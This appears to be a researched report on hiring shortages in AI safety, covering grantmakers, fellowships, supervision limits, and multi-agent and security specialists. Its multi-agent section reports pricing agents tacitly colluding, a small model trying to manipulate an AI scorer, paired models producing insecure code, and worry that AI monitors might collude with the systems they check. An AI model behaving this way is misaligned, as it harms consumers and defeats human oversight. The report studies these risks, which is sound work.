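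Alexander recalled Hazell saying that grantmakers needed perhaps six or more years of work experience, which would explain why so few applicants were suitable. Muehlhauser disagreed. He named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired straight from university or during or soon after graduate school. He said all four had directed a great deal of money within 18 months. He added that specialist posts did require experience, and that a team could take only so many juniors before it needed more managers. Hazell clarified that he did not think grantmakers had to be senior, though senior people were harder to find.

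Coefficient Giving's hiring supports Muehlhauser's view, and so does MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises places for fellows to work as junior grantmakers. Long experience is not essential for getting the job. Whether it leads to better grants is less certain, because the amount of money someone has given away is little evidence of how well they chose. One grantmaker, who had started young, told Zurek that even experienced policy advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked, so their experience is worth less than it seems.

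### Policy staff who know the technology and government

Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand how government works. They may not know which agency could regulate a model, or how Congress and the executive branch divide the work. They can read about the formal rules, but knowing when to raise an issue and how to work with opponents comes mostly from experience. Employers therefore wanted people with direct government experience who could also explain technical matters to non-specialists. BlueDot Impact describes a similar policy lead, who has government contacts and experience turning research into short briefings.

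Some of the scarcity comes from rules and geography. A job may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and the work is concentrated in capitals such as Washington and Brussels.

The evidence is thin. The 2024 MATS study excluded governance organisations, and the second study interviewed only a few. Zurek found almost no recent public information on hiring by these organisations, and was less certain about policy than about any other part of the field. The fullest public source in the review dated from 2023, and the newer data pointing to a shortage of people with both kinds of knowledge was unpublished. Such people may well be scarce, but these sources don't show how many more of them employers need.

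### Founders and leaders

Zurek suspected that the field needed more founders but found no solid evidence that it did. Most claims about a shortage are based on anecdotes, and no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) seemed to have published figures on how many promising founders it could find. There might instead be plenty of founders who lack support.

Interviews with existing employers are a poor way to find out how many Connectors the field needs. A reader of the 2024 MATS report compared asking organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation usually needs one, and its hiring plans don't include the people who might start the next ten organisations. The report, by yams and colleagues, deliberately said little about founders.

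Muehlhauser describes a lack of founders as a second limit on Coefficient Giving's plans for new projects. But he adds that his staff have found successful founders by searching outside their usual contacts, which suggests that part of the shortage comes from having too few people to search for them.

There is slightly more evidence about leaders of existing organisations. 80,000 Hours reports a lack of executive talent, and Zurek had heard of several long searches for a new head. In a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, respondents ranked leadership and strategy among the most valuable skills to recruit in 2024. Much of the AI safety field grew out of this movement, but the survey covered the whole movement, not only AI safety. Vacancies may also understate the problem, because a researcher may take over out of duty if nobody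 suitable applies, and the post then counts as filled.

### Experienced people in other fields

Zurek wrote that outside AI safety there were almost no pools of candidates with field-building experience, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. Two readers found this hard to believe. Zurek explained to one that such people existed but were hard to find, because they had no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mentioned field-building. The other answered that many of them were on LinkedIn and that AI safety organisations might be looking in the wrong places. This reader pointed to labour, religious and voter-registration groups, and to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club has organised for some 130 years and has a chapter in every American state.

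*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with employers and recruiters. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on how hard it was to enter the field, so the sample probably over-represents frustrated people.

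Some employers have reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Others seem to reject whole professions. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If that view is common, employers are turning away some of the people most likely to have the government experience they told MATS and BlueDot they could not find.

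## Why do posts stay empty when thousands of people apply?

Most newcomers to technical AI safety try to enter through a fellowship, a paid, time-limited placement in which they do supervised research or policy work. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Zurek still expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, probably at least as many people as the whole field employs. Yet many programmes did not fill all their places, and employers said they could not find the people they needed.

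These figures are rough. Zurek took the acceptance rates from her own research, which she had not yet published. The total includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, which accepts about 20 per cent of applicants according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. It may also count someone twice if they complete two programmes in a year.

MATS has published more precise figures for its summer 2026 fellowship in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

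| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS made its largest cut, of 1,187 people, before any mentor had considered them, to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. A rejection at that stage shows only that other applicants scored higher. Later, 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list instead of getting an offer. The programme has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, and in this case it seems to have run out of places before it ran out of people mentors would consider.

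Zurek thought some policy fellowships had left places empty because too few applicants met the basic requirements. But she also warned that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each and probably reject some promising people more or less by chance.

A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good an applicant has to be, because it covers only one programme and many people apply to several. Someone who applied to five programmes, each accepting 3 per cent, would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. They aren't, since a strong applicant may get several offers and a weak one none. One forum user made the same point about low acceptance rates by noting that Walmart accepts about 2.6 per cent of applicants in Washington, DC.

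### The argument over talent gaps

People have argued about this puzzle since at least 2015. In the early years of effective altruism, money was short. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that the organisation's salaries were about £15,000 a year. Many supporters planned to help by taking well-paid jobs and donating.

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that focusing on funding gaps had become a mistake. It considered a cause constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than donating that worker's salary. AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good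 proposals. Other wealthy donors wanted to pay for researchers but believed there were too few. 80,000 Hours expected higher salaries to help little, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

This definition is quite different from the economists' definition of a shortage. It measures how much a worker would help the cause, regardless of whether anyone has opened a post. A field could be badly "talent constrained" in this sense and still have no vacancies. Some of the donors in the 2015 example also doubted that safety research could make progress at all, which is a reason not to create jobs.

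Many readers took the message to mean that the field needed them. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous forum post from February 2019, describes the result for one applicant. The writer applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. They had been told how badly the community needed people, but came to feel that it meant other, more capable people.

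The jobs were in research, grantmaking and movement-building, and many had nothing to do with AI. Some of the applications also failed for reasons other than merit. One employer decided not to hire anyone, another never replied, and the writer withdrew from three processes. Another user reported better results from 2018, including a place on an Oxford research programme that had rejected the writer after 50 hours of work. Still, this was not just one person's bad luck, because the writer knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five jobs without getting one.

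In November 2018, 80,000 Hours listed nine misconceptions in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* and accepted part of the blame for them. It now said that fields lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general. The narrower the set of skills, the harder the post is to fill, so a talent gap can be a sign that most people *can't* easily help. It also calculated that if a typical employer accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will accept 3 to 30 per cent and still turn most people away.

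Employers who say they can't find anyone and applicants who say they can't get a job could both be right, because they are describing different people. The field is short of research leads, though it has more than enough people who would like to become one. Suppose an organisation wants someone to lead a research team and gets 300 applications. Only two of the applicants could do the job, and both take offers elsewhere. The post stays empty, and the other 298 are rejected.

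80,000 Hours traced the shortage of particular skills to large funders, who entered the field from about 2014 and raised demand for certain posts faster than people could learn to fill them. This is close to the dynamic shortage that Arrow and Capron described. Training should eventually catch up in such a shortage, but by 2026 the field had thousands of trainees and was still short of experienced people. The difficulty lies in getting from being a trainee to being able to work alone.

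### How supervision limits hiring

A junior researcher needs someone to help choose a research question, check the results and notice when an experiment is measuring the wrong thing. The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 said a senior person can do this for only a few juniors before the work gets worse. An organisation's supervision capacity is the number of juniors it can guide without the work getting worse.

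An organisation whose senior staff have no time left to supervise may be right not to hire another junior, even if it has the money. It looks instead for people who need little guidance, and so do all its competitors. A bad hire would take up time the senior staff don't have, so managers give most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves or knowing a respected colleague who has. Most juniors lack these connections, so they are turned away and never gain the experience they would need to supervise others.

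This explains both the rejections and the empty posts. But MATS did not measure how many juniors a senior could supervise, or whether the work suffered beyond that number.

Edith Penrose made the same argument about firms in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She argued that managers learn things on the job that are specific to their firm. A firm can't buy this knowledge, so its existing managers limit how fast it can grow (Langlois, *Edith Penrose*, 2024). Economists later named this the Penrose effect. It limits how fast a firm grows but not how large it can become, because new recruits eventually become experienced managers.

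*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a study of Japanese firms in American industries, uses Penrose's theory to predict that a firm that grows fast in one period should grow more slowly in the next, because its managers can't cope with the extra demands on them. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018), a later study of listed manufacturers, describes this effect as one of the less investigated parts of the theory.

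AI safety offers some chances to test Penrose's claim. The funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Zurek guessed that they could not have grown faster without losing quality. If Penrose was right, both teams' growth should now slow, even if they have money for more posts.

Penrose's theory doesn't fit AI safety perfectly. It concerns knowledge of one particular firm, but much of what a senior safety researcher knows is useful anywhere in the field. An organisation can therefore increase its supervision capacity quickly by hiring a senior researcher from another one. The field gains no capacity from this, because the other organisation loses the same amount.

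### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how supervision could limit the whole field. It starts with 100 seniors, each supervising three juniors, so there are 300 junior places, all filled. In a year, a third of the juniors finish their training. Of those 100, half become seniors and half leave the field. Ten of the original seniors also leave.

The field now has 100 + 50 − 10 = 140 seniors, who can supervise 420 juniors. Since 200 juniors remain, there are 220 openings. If 5,000 people apply, 4.4 per cent get in. If 10,000 apply, only 2.2 per cent get in, and the field grows no faster.

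Suppose employers can also fund 180 senior posts. Only 140 seniors exist, so 40 posts stay empty while 4,780 of the 5,000 applicants are looking for work. If twice as many people applied, the same 40 posts would stay empty and 9,780 applicants would be looking for work.

The number of seniors grows each year by

juniors per senior × share who finish × share of those who become seniors − share of seniors who leave

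which here is 3 × 1/3 × 1/2 − 1/10, or 40 per cent. The share of finishing juniors who become seniors matters a great deal, as the next table shows. The last column assumes that employers fill every opening and that a tenth of seniors leave each year.

| Finishing juniors who become seniors | Seniors after one year | Junior places | Openings | Seniors after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 140 | 420 | 220 | 538 |
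| A quarter | 115 | 345 | 145 | 201 |
| A tenth | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 90 | 270 | 70 | 59 |

When only a tenth of juniors become seniors, the field takes in 100 new juniors every year but never grows. It would still look busy from outside, with thousands of people competing for those places.

Asking each senior to supervise more people can leave the field with fewer seniors and fewer junior places in the long run. Suppose every senior takes four juniors, and only a quarter of those who finish become seniors because each gets less attention. The field has more junior places at first, but after five years it has about 285 seniors and 1,140 junior places, compared with 538 and 1,613 if each senior had taken only three.

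Recruiting experienced people from other fields works better. Twenty extra seniors would create 60 more openings for juniors at the end of the first year, or 40 if each senior recruit took up one supervised place while learning the field. Anthropic (2026) is trying something similar with a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, who need no background in machine learning. Each resident gets a mentor, so even this route uses some supervision at the start.

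Three juniors per senior is a guess, and it may be too high. MATS has about 1.2 fellows per mentor. With that ratio and the other assumptions unchanged, the model would have 52 openings after a year instead of 220. But many mentors have other jobs where they may supervise more people, so the MATS ratio could be too low for the field as a whole. In the model, all seniors are also interchangeable, although an interpretability specialist may be little help to someone drafting regulations.

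### Other explanations

Supervision is only one possible cause. A lack of funded jobs would explain why good applicants get rejected, but not why a funded post stays empty. METR's experience suggests that some organisations are short of people, not money. Its head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. METR had 35 staff, wanted to be many times larger, and was advertising posts at up to $503,000 a year. An employer that is recruiting has a reason to emphasise how much it needs people, but the salaries METR offered suggest that the need was real.

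We can learn little from Barnes's account about organisations with fewer donors. Zurek thought that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some broad categories of projects. An organisation in one of those categories could have excellent candidates and no way to pay them. A campaign group can therefore be short of money even when a leading evaluator has plenty.

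Large organisations may also have money and supervisors but no permission to hire. Some of MATS's interviewees said internal headcount limits had stopped their teams from growing when they clearly had the capacity. Like a lack of money, these limits lead to rejections without leaving any advertised post empty. MATS doesn't say how many organisations had this problem, so it could be common or rare.

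Some posts stay empty because employers ask for too much in one person. Zurek heard that many operations and field-building jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Suppose that 300 people apply for a job, and that one in five has run an operations team, one in five knows AI safety well and one in five has managed a budget of the right size. If these qualities are unrelated, only two or three applicants will have all three. Dropping the AI safety requirement would raise that to about 12. In practice, even fewer applicants would probably have all three, because few experienced managers know AI safety well.

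Strict requirements can be reasonable even when they leave a post empty. A head of operations who misunderstands the organisation's purpose, for example, could do more harm than a vacancy. But an employer that has rejected hundreds of people has good reason to check which requirements are necessary for the job.

Managers' preference for people they already know is harder to judge. It makes sense when supervision is scarce, since a colleague who has worked with someone for months knows far more about them than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But it also favors people who live in the right city or did the right fellowship. Employers can't easily find out how much they lose by it, because they never see how the strangers they rejected would have performed.

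Rules about location and nationality exclude people from technical posts, as well as the policy posts already described, before anyone looks at their skill. Anthropic says most of its full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco, and the 2019 post's writer gave up on a job as chief operating officer because of visa problems. A reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. A government may have no choice about requiring citizenship, but a nonprofit can usually choose whether to require staff to work from an office in Berkeley.

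Of these explanations, scarce supervision and demanding combinations of skills probably account for most of the empty posts in technical research and operations, because employers with money to spend describe both problems. Citizenship and clearance requirements may matter more for some government posts. This judgement rests on interviews and individual cases, and employers are more likely to notice a lack of good candidates than a fault in their own hiring.

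Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time and seeing whether posts fill.

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Pay for more junior posts without adding seniors | If the employer fills them and the work stays good, money was the limit. If it leaves the money unspent or the work gets worse, supervision was. |
| Lift a headcount limit | The team soon hires people it had already judged good enough. |
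| Drop one requirement, or split the post in two | Suitable people apply, and the person hired does the job well. |
| Hide from assessors which candidates their colleagues know | More strangers pass, and they later do as well as people with connections. |
| Offer the same post with remote work or help with a visa | More applicants pass the same test. |

Employers could learn much of this without an experiment. For each vacancy, they would need to record how many applicants met each requirement, why they rejected the best of the others, and whether anyone had time to supervise a less experienced person. MATS's fellowship figures are a start, but they don't show whether mentors left 615 of the people they saw unranked because those people lacked the skills or because the mentors lacked the time.

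## How scarce are experts in multi-agent systems and secure software?

Expertise in multi-agent systems and secure software is becoming more important as companies hand work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Multi-agent experts study how AI systems interact with one another and with people. Secure software experts design, check and maintain programs so that attackers cannot make them misbehave. Hardly anyone has tried to count multi-agent experts. Several organisations survey security workers every year, but they ask about cybersecurity in general, and only part of that work involves AI.

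### What multi-agent experts know

In an invented example, two petrol stations across the road from each other each let an AI agent set their price. Petrol costs the stations €1.50 a litre, and each agent can charge €1.70 or €1.64. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from the cheaper station, or half from each if the prices are equal, so each agent's daily profit depends on what its rival charges.

| | Rival charges €1.70 | Rival charges €1.64 |
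|---|---|---|
| Agent charges €1.70 | €100 | €0 |
| Agent charges €1.64 | €140 | €70 |

The developer tests one agent against a simulated rival that always charges €1.70. The agent cuts its price because €140 a day is better than €100. It passes because it breaks no law, sends no messages to competitors and saves drivers money, and the other agent passes the same test.

Once the agents are at work, each faces a rival that reacts. If one cuts its price, the other matches it the next day, and both then earn €70 a day. Over a week, the agent that made the cut earns €560 instead of the €700 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. Both agents learn from experience that cutting prices lowers their earnings, so both keep charging €1.70. Drivers pay six cents a litre more than they need to, although neither agent has contacted the other.

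Explaining and preventing this takes several kinds of expertise. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a game theorist would see from the table that the rival's speed of response matters most. Mechanism design is the work of finding rules that produce a desired outcome. If the stations could change prices only once a week, an agent that planned one week ahead would cut its price, because it would earn €980 in the first week, but an agent that planned three weeks ahead would not, because its rival would match the cut in the second week. The designer would therefore have to find out how far ahead the agents plan.

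Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the others are trying to solve. Distributed-systems engineers build software that runs on many machines and keeps working when some of them fail or send false information. In a system with thousands of agents, these engineers would be the ones to record which agent did what and to stop one agent's error from spreading.

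Something like the petrol example may already have happened. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing software from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. Higher margins are only indirect evidence of this, but other researchers have seen simple learning algorithms learn to collude in simulated markets.

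### Why testing one model at a time is not enough

According to Hammond and colleagues, developers test AI systems in isolation, and the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single system. Much of it concerns alignment, but both pricing agents are already aligned, since each does what its owner wants. The harm comes from how the agents respond to each other, which someone who has spent years studying single models may never have had to analyse.

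Hammond and colleagues also trained a small language model on documents that mentioned how such models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring, and never when told that a person would. A developer who had tested it only with people would have missed this behaviour. The model was small and old, and its training documents came close to suggesting the manipulation, so the 4 per cent figure can't be applied to current systems.

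Some dangers appear only when models are combined. The report describes a study by Jones and colleagues in which single models produced a certain kind of insecure code less than 3 per cent of the time. Two models working together, one capable but cautious and the other weaker but with fewer safeguards, produced it 43 per cent of the time.

Testers can't run every combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the result may also depend on the order in which they meet and what each knows about the others. A tester needs some theory to decide which combinations are worth testing.

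Hammond and colleagues list a lot of work that nobody had done by early 2025. Most research on collusion between AI systems was speculative or used very simple settings. Researchers had ways of training agents to reward one another for cooperating, but had done little to apply them to agents based on language models. Several plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on one system checking another, but very few people had investigated whether the two might collude. Hammond and colleagues also ask for help with multi-agent security from security experts, distributed-systems engineers, social scientists and policymakers.

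The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the report and employs its lead author. The foundation has an interest in persuading people that the subject deserves more researchers, which is a reason for caution about how urgent the work is. But readers can see the gap in testing for themselves in the pricing example.

### How many people work on multi-agent safety?

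There is no reliable headcount. McAleese's lists of the AI safety field sort people by organisation and don't show what each person studies. The report by Hammond and colleagues has 44 authors from about 30 institutions, including seven authors affiliated with Google DeepMind, so the expertise exists. But some of the authors are advisers or minor contributors, and many are academics with other research to do, so the list can't be used to count full-time specialists.

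Counting publications would not help much in estimating how many experts there are, because a count of every paper on multi-agent learning would include a lot of work on robots and games by people who have never considered safety. Hammond and colleagues note that until recently most research on multi-agent systems dealt with pure cooperation, where all the agents share a goal, or pure competition, as in a two-player board game. Many of the risks arise between agents whose interests partly conflict.

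Applications to the foundation's own PhD fellowship give a better idea of how many people are coming into the subject. The fellowship received 177 applications for its first cohort (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). A year later it received 240 and chose 14 people, or 5.8 per cent (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

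The 14 fellowships awarded each year add fewer than 14 experts to the field, because most fellows had already started a PhD and would probably have finished it anyway. Fellows get money for computing and conferences, but only the highest-ranked applicants also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs. The fellowship may do more to steer students towards multi-agent problems than to increase the number of students. The 2026 fellows also have varied interests. One is investigating how agents might coordinate covertly, while others study how AI can help people deliberate or reach a consensus, which is useful but would not help anyone test a group of pricing agents.

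Money for research has grown much faster than the fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants included $500,000 over about four years for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Later grants were typically smaller. Eugene Vinitsky, for example, received $150,974 for work on agents that adapt quickly and safely to new teams. In 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a $10 million fund for research on large populations of interacting agents, according to Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a listing on a website for grant-seekers. A separate scheme offered early-career researchers up to £100,000 each and closed in August (Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Research Grants*).

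The $10 million fund would pay for about 66 projects if every grant were as large as Vinitsky's. Each project would need at least one person able to lead it, and a PhD takes years. These are the conditions for a dynamic shortage, in which demand rises faster than training can respond, but it is safer to call the specialism small than to say it has a shortage. No employer or funder has published figures showing the usual signs of one, such as unfilled posts, long searches or rising pay for multi-agent specialists. The 226 applicants whom the fellowship turned down also suggest that places are scarcer than interested students.

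### Three kinds of security work

Security employs far more people, but the phrase "security expert" covers jobs with little in common. Three of them matter here.

- **Engineers who protect AI models** work mostly at frontier labs. As well as guarding the weights, they limit what AI agents may do on the company's systems.
- **Maintainers** look after software that is already in use. They check reports of flaws, write repairs and release new versions. Many maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect, and do it unpaid in their spare time.
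- **Specialists in formal verification** prove mathematically that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do.

To check a bank's program for moving money between two accounts, a tester might try a thousand transfers and confirm that the total in the two accounts never changes. A verification specialist would prove that the total stays the same for every possible transfer, including ones that no tester would think of. However, the proof covers only what the specification states. If someone asks to transfer minus €50, the program might move €50 from the recipient's account to the sender's. The proof would still be correct, because the total would not change. The specialist should have added a rule to the specification that the amount must be positive.

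Someone who is good at one of these jobs may need years to learn another. A lab can't hire an expert in proofs to protect its model weights, and neither that expert nor a specialist in protecting weights would necessarily know how to repair an old program without breaking the thousands of others that depend on it. The large workforce surveys don't separate the three jobs.

### Missing skills and missing people

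The best-known survey comes from ISC2, a membership organisation that also certifies cybersecurity professionals. Until 2024 it published an estimate of how many more workers the world needed. That year it put the workforce at 5.5 million people and the number needed at 10.2 million, according to *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*, an article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That left a gap of about 4.7 million workers.

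ISC2 calculated the gap of 4.7 million workers by asking people how many staff their organisations required to be properly secure, then subtracting the number already working. The figure measures need rather than the number of vacancies. In 2024 the workforce grew by only 0.1 per cent, after 8.7 per cent the year before, and respondents blamed a lack of budget.

ISC2 dropped the estimate in ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), because respondents now considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing people. The study surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers. (ISC2 (2026) released the next edition on 9 December 2026.)

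A team of ten with every post filled still has a skills gap if nobody on it knows how to secure an AI agent. It could train someone it already employs. Another team may have all the skills it needs but a headcount gap, with two empty posts and too few hours to do the work. Training won't help that team, so it has to hire people or do less.

In the 2025 study, 59 per cent of respondents said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. They named AI most often (41 per cent), and 28 per cent named application security, the closest category to secure software. Meanwhile, the share who thought their team had the right number of staff rose from 30 to 34 per cent.

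The reasons respondents gave show that "skills gap" is still partly a matter of money.

| Cause of skills needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cannot find people with the right skills | 30% |
| No budget to hire enough people | 29% |
| Cannot keep people with in-demand skills | 23% |
| The organisation adopts new technology before it has the skills to secure it | 21% |
| Can find the right people but cannot afford them | 10% |

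Only the first cause is clearly a lack of suitable candidates, and even then the employer may be offering too little. In the same study, 39 per cent of respondents reported a hiring freeze and 24 per cent reported layoffs in cybersecurity. Employers may also be advertising for the wrong skills. Among security professionals, 44 per cent thought AI skills were in high demand, but only 27 per cent of hiring managers prioritised them when recruiting.

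*The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a smaller survey by the SANS Institute, reached a similar conclusion. Sixty per cent of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27 per cent attributed breaches to gaps in their capabilities. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both benefit when employers decide their staff need to learn more. Their findings could still be right, but most of the answers are people's opinions of their own teams, whose skills nobody tested.

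Job advertisements avoid that problem and show weaker demand. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that American employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025. The figures come from CyberSN, a staffing firm, which removed duplicates and sorted the postings by type of work. 2025 was an unusually strong year, and the 2026 total was only about 4 per cent lower than that of 2024. But it was still the lowest in the four years CyberSN has tracked, which is hard to reconcile with a growing general shortage of security workers.

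Employers are also asking for AI skills more often. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that these skills appeared in 28.5 per cent of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, twice the share of a year earlier. Senior roles grew by 65 per cent and junior ones by 5.9 per cent. By contrast, CyberSN's American figures show a 38.9 per cent fall in postings for chief information security officers. Both counts may be accurate, because they cover different countries and define senior jobs differently, but they do not justify a firm conclusion about demand for senior staff. The low growth in junior roles resembles what AI safety applicants have found.

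### Demand for people who protect AI models

Demand for people who can secure AI systems has grown. In CyberSN's data, postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in a year when total cybersecurity postings fell by a quarter. They numbered only about 2,400, or 1 per cent of all cybersecurity postings, so a few large companies starting to use the title could account for the increase.

AI labs want these skills too. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, in which nearly half of the posts at AI labs required information security skills. But 80,000 Hours lists jobs according to how much it thinks they will help, and it considers AI security important, so the share might be quite different across all the labs' vacancies. A post can also require some knowledge of security without being a security job, such as an engineering post that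 involves building tests for dangerous capabilities.

Zurek found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although some organisations now offer fellowships to senior security professionals. The lack of training makes a shortage more likely in AI security than in general cybersecurity. Labs could recruit from the much larger general cybersecurity workforce, and the fall in job postings elsewhere should make that easier. A bank's security engineer already knows how to control access and detect intruders, and would mainly have to learn how companies train and run AI models.

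*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the work that more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society named and ranked as most important. The researchers interviewed them individually and refined the results at a workshop. The top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which is a job for policy specialists. Several other priorities need technical staff, and the last column of the table suggests who might do the work.

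| Rank for importance | Priority | Likely specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may do and which systems they may reach | Security engineers, multi-agent experts |
| 4 | Hardware that protects weights and data while a model runs | Hardware and security engineers |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Machine-learning and software-security researchers |
| 8 | Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights | Hardware engineers |
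| 9 | Proofs that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions | Formal verification specialists |

An important task can still be a poor use of another specialist. When the same experts ranked priorities by cost-effectiveness, secure code generation and formal verification, which came fifth and ninth for importance, were not among the top six. They ranked a shared collection of trusted security tools and guidance first, which a few generalists could probably build.

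The paper discloses that some of its authors could gain from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI labs, and two of them founded it. Another founded Watertight AI, whose products fit the paper's recommendations on agents and formal verification. RAND, the research organisation where several of the authors work, told the paper's reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The ranking also depends on which 20 or so people the researchers chose. It is good evidence of what well-placed experts want done, but it doesn't measure how many workers employers have failed to find.

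### More flaws to repair

In 2026 AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software. In April Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their own programs. This arrangement, called Project Glasswing, let defenders start looking for flaws before attackers had similar tools. But people still have to deal with whatever AI systems find.

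A better flaw-finder speeds up the search for flaws but not the work that follows a report. The maintainer must first reproduce the flaw, because the report may be wrong or may repeat an earlier one. A real flaw then needs a fix that doesn't break other features. The maintainer tests the fix, releases a new version and tries to get users to install it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a project's maintainers can spend 40 hours a week on security. They get 10 reports a week, each of which takes an hour to check. Four are real, and each of those takes five hours to fix. The work takes 30 hours a week, which is manageable, but it could quickly exceed the 40 available if more reports came in.

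| Situation | Hours checking | Hours repairing | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reports, 4 real | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 reports, still 4 real | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 30 reports, 12 real | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 30 reports, 12 real, AI does all the checking | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, and AI drafts repairs that take 2 hours to review | 0 | 24 | 24 |

If AI tools triple the number of reports, the maintainers can't keep up even when all the extra reports are false. If the extra reports are as good as the old ones, the backlog grows by 50 hours a week. After ten weeks, the same maintainers would need more than 12 weeks to clear it, even if no new reports arrived. AI that checks reports helps, but the maintainers catch up only when it also does most of the repair work. Someone with enough experience must still review those repairs, because a bad one can introduce a new flaw.

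Maintainers also have less time to get fixes to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of attacks on software whose published fixes had not yet reached users. A freely downloadable AI model compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but the researchers could not do the same with Chrome. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models. Now that they are cheap, saving up fixes for a monthly release is riskier, and releasing each one immediately is more work.

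Paid staff have not seen a clear change in their workload. In a July survey by ISC2 (2026) on how AI is changing cybersecurity jobs, 35 per cent of respondents said they spent less time on hands-on work, 32 per cent said they spent more, and the rest saw no change. Most (62 per cent) did not believe AI had reduced the need for basic security skills.

If AI takes over the search for flaws, employers should want fewer people who find them and more who repair them. Zorz reports that postings for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half in 2026, a much steeper fall than in cybersecurity as a whole. AI may be the reason, but employers might also have cut the work to save money. There is little sign of extra demand for people who repair flaws. The share of postings for engineers and analysts who run and monitor defences has fallen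 from 47.1 to 41.5 per cent since 2023, while compliance and risk work has grown.

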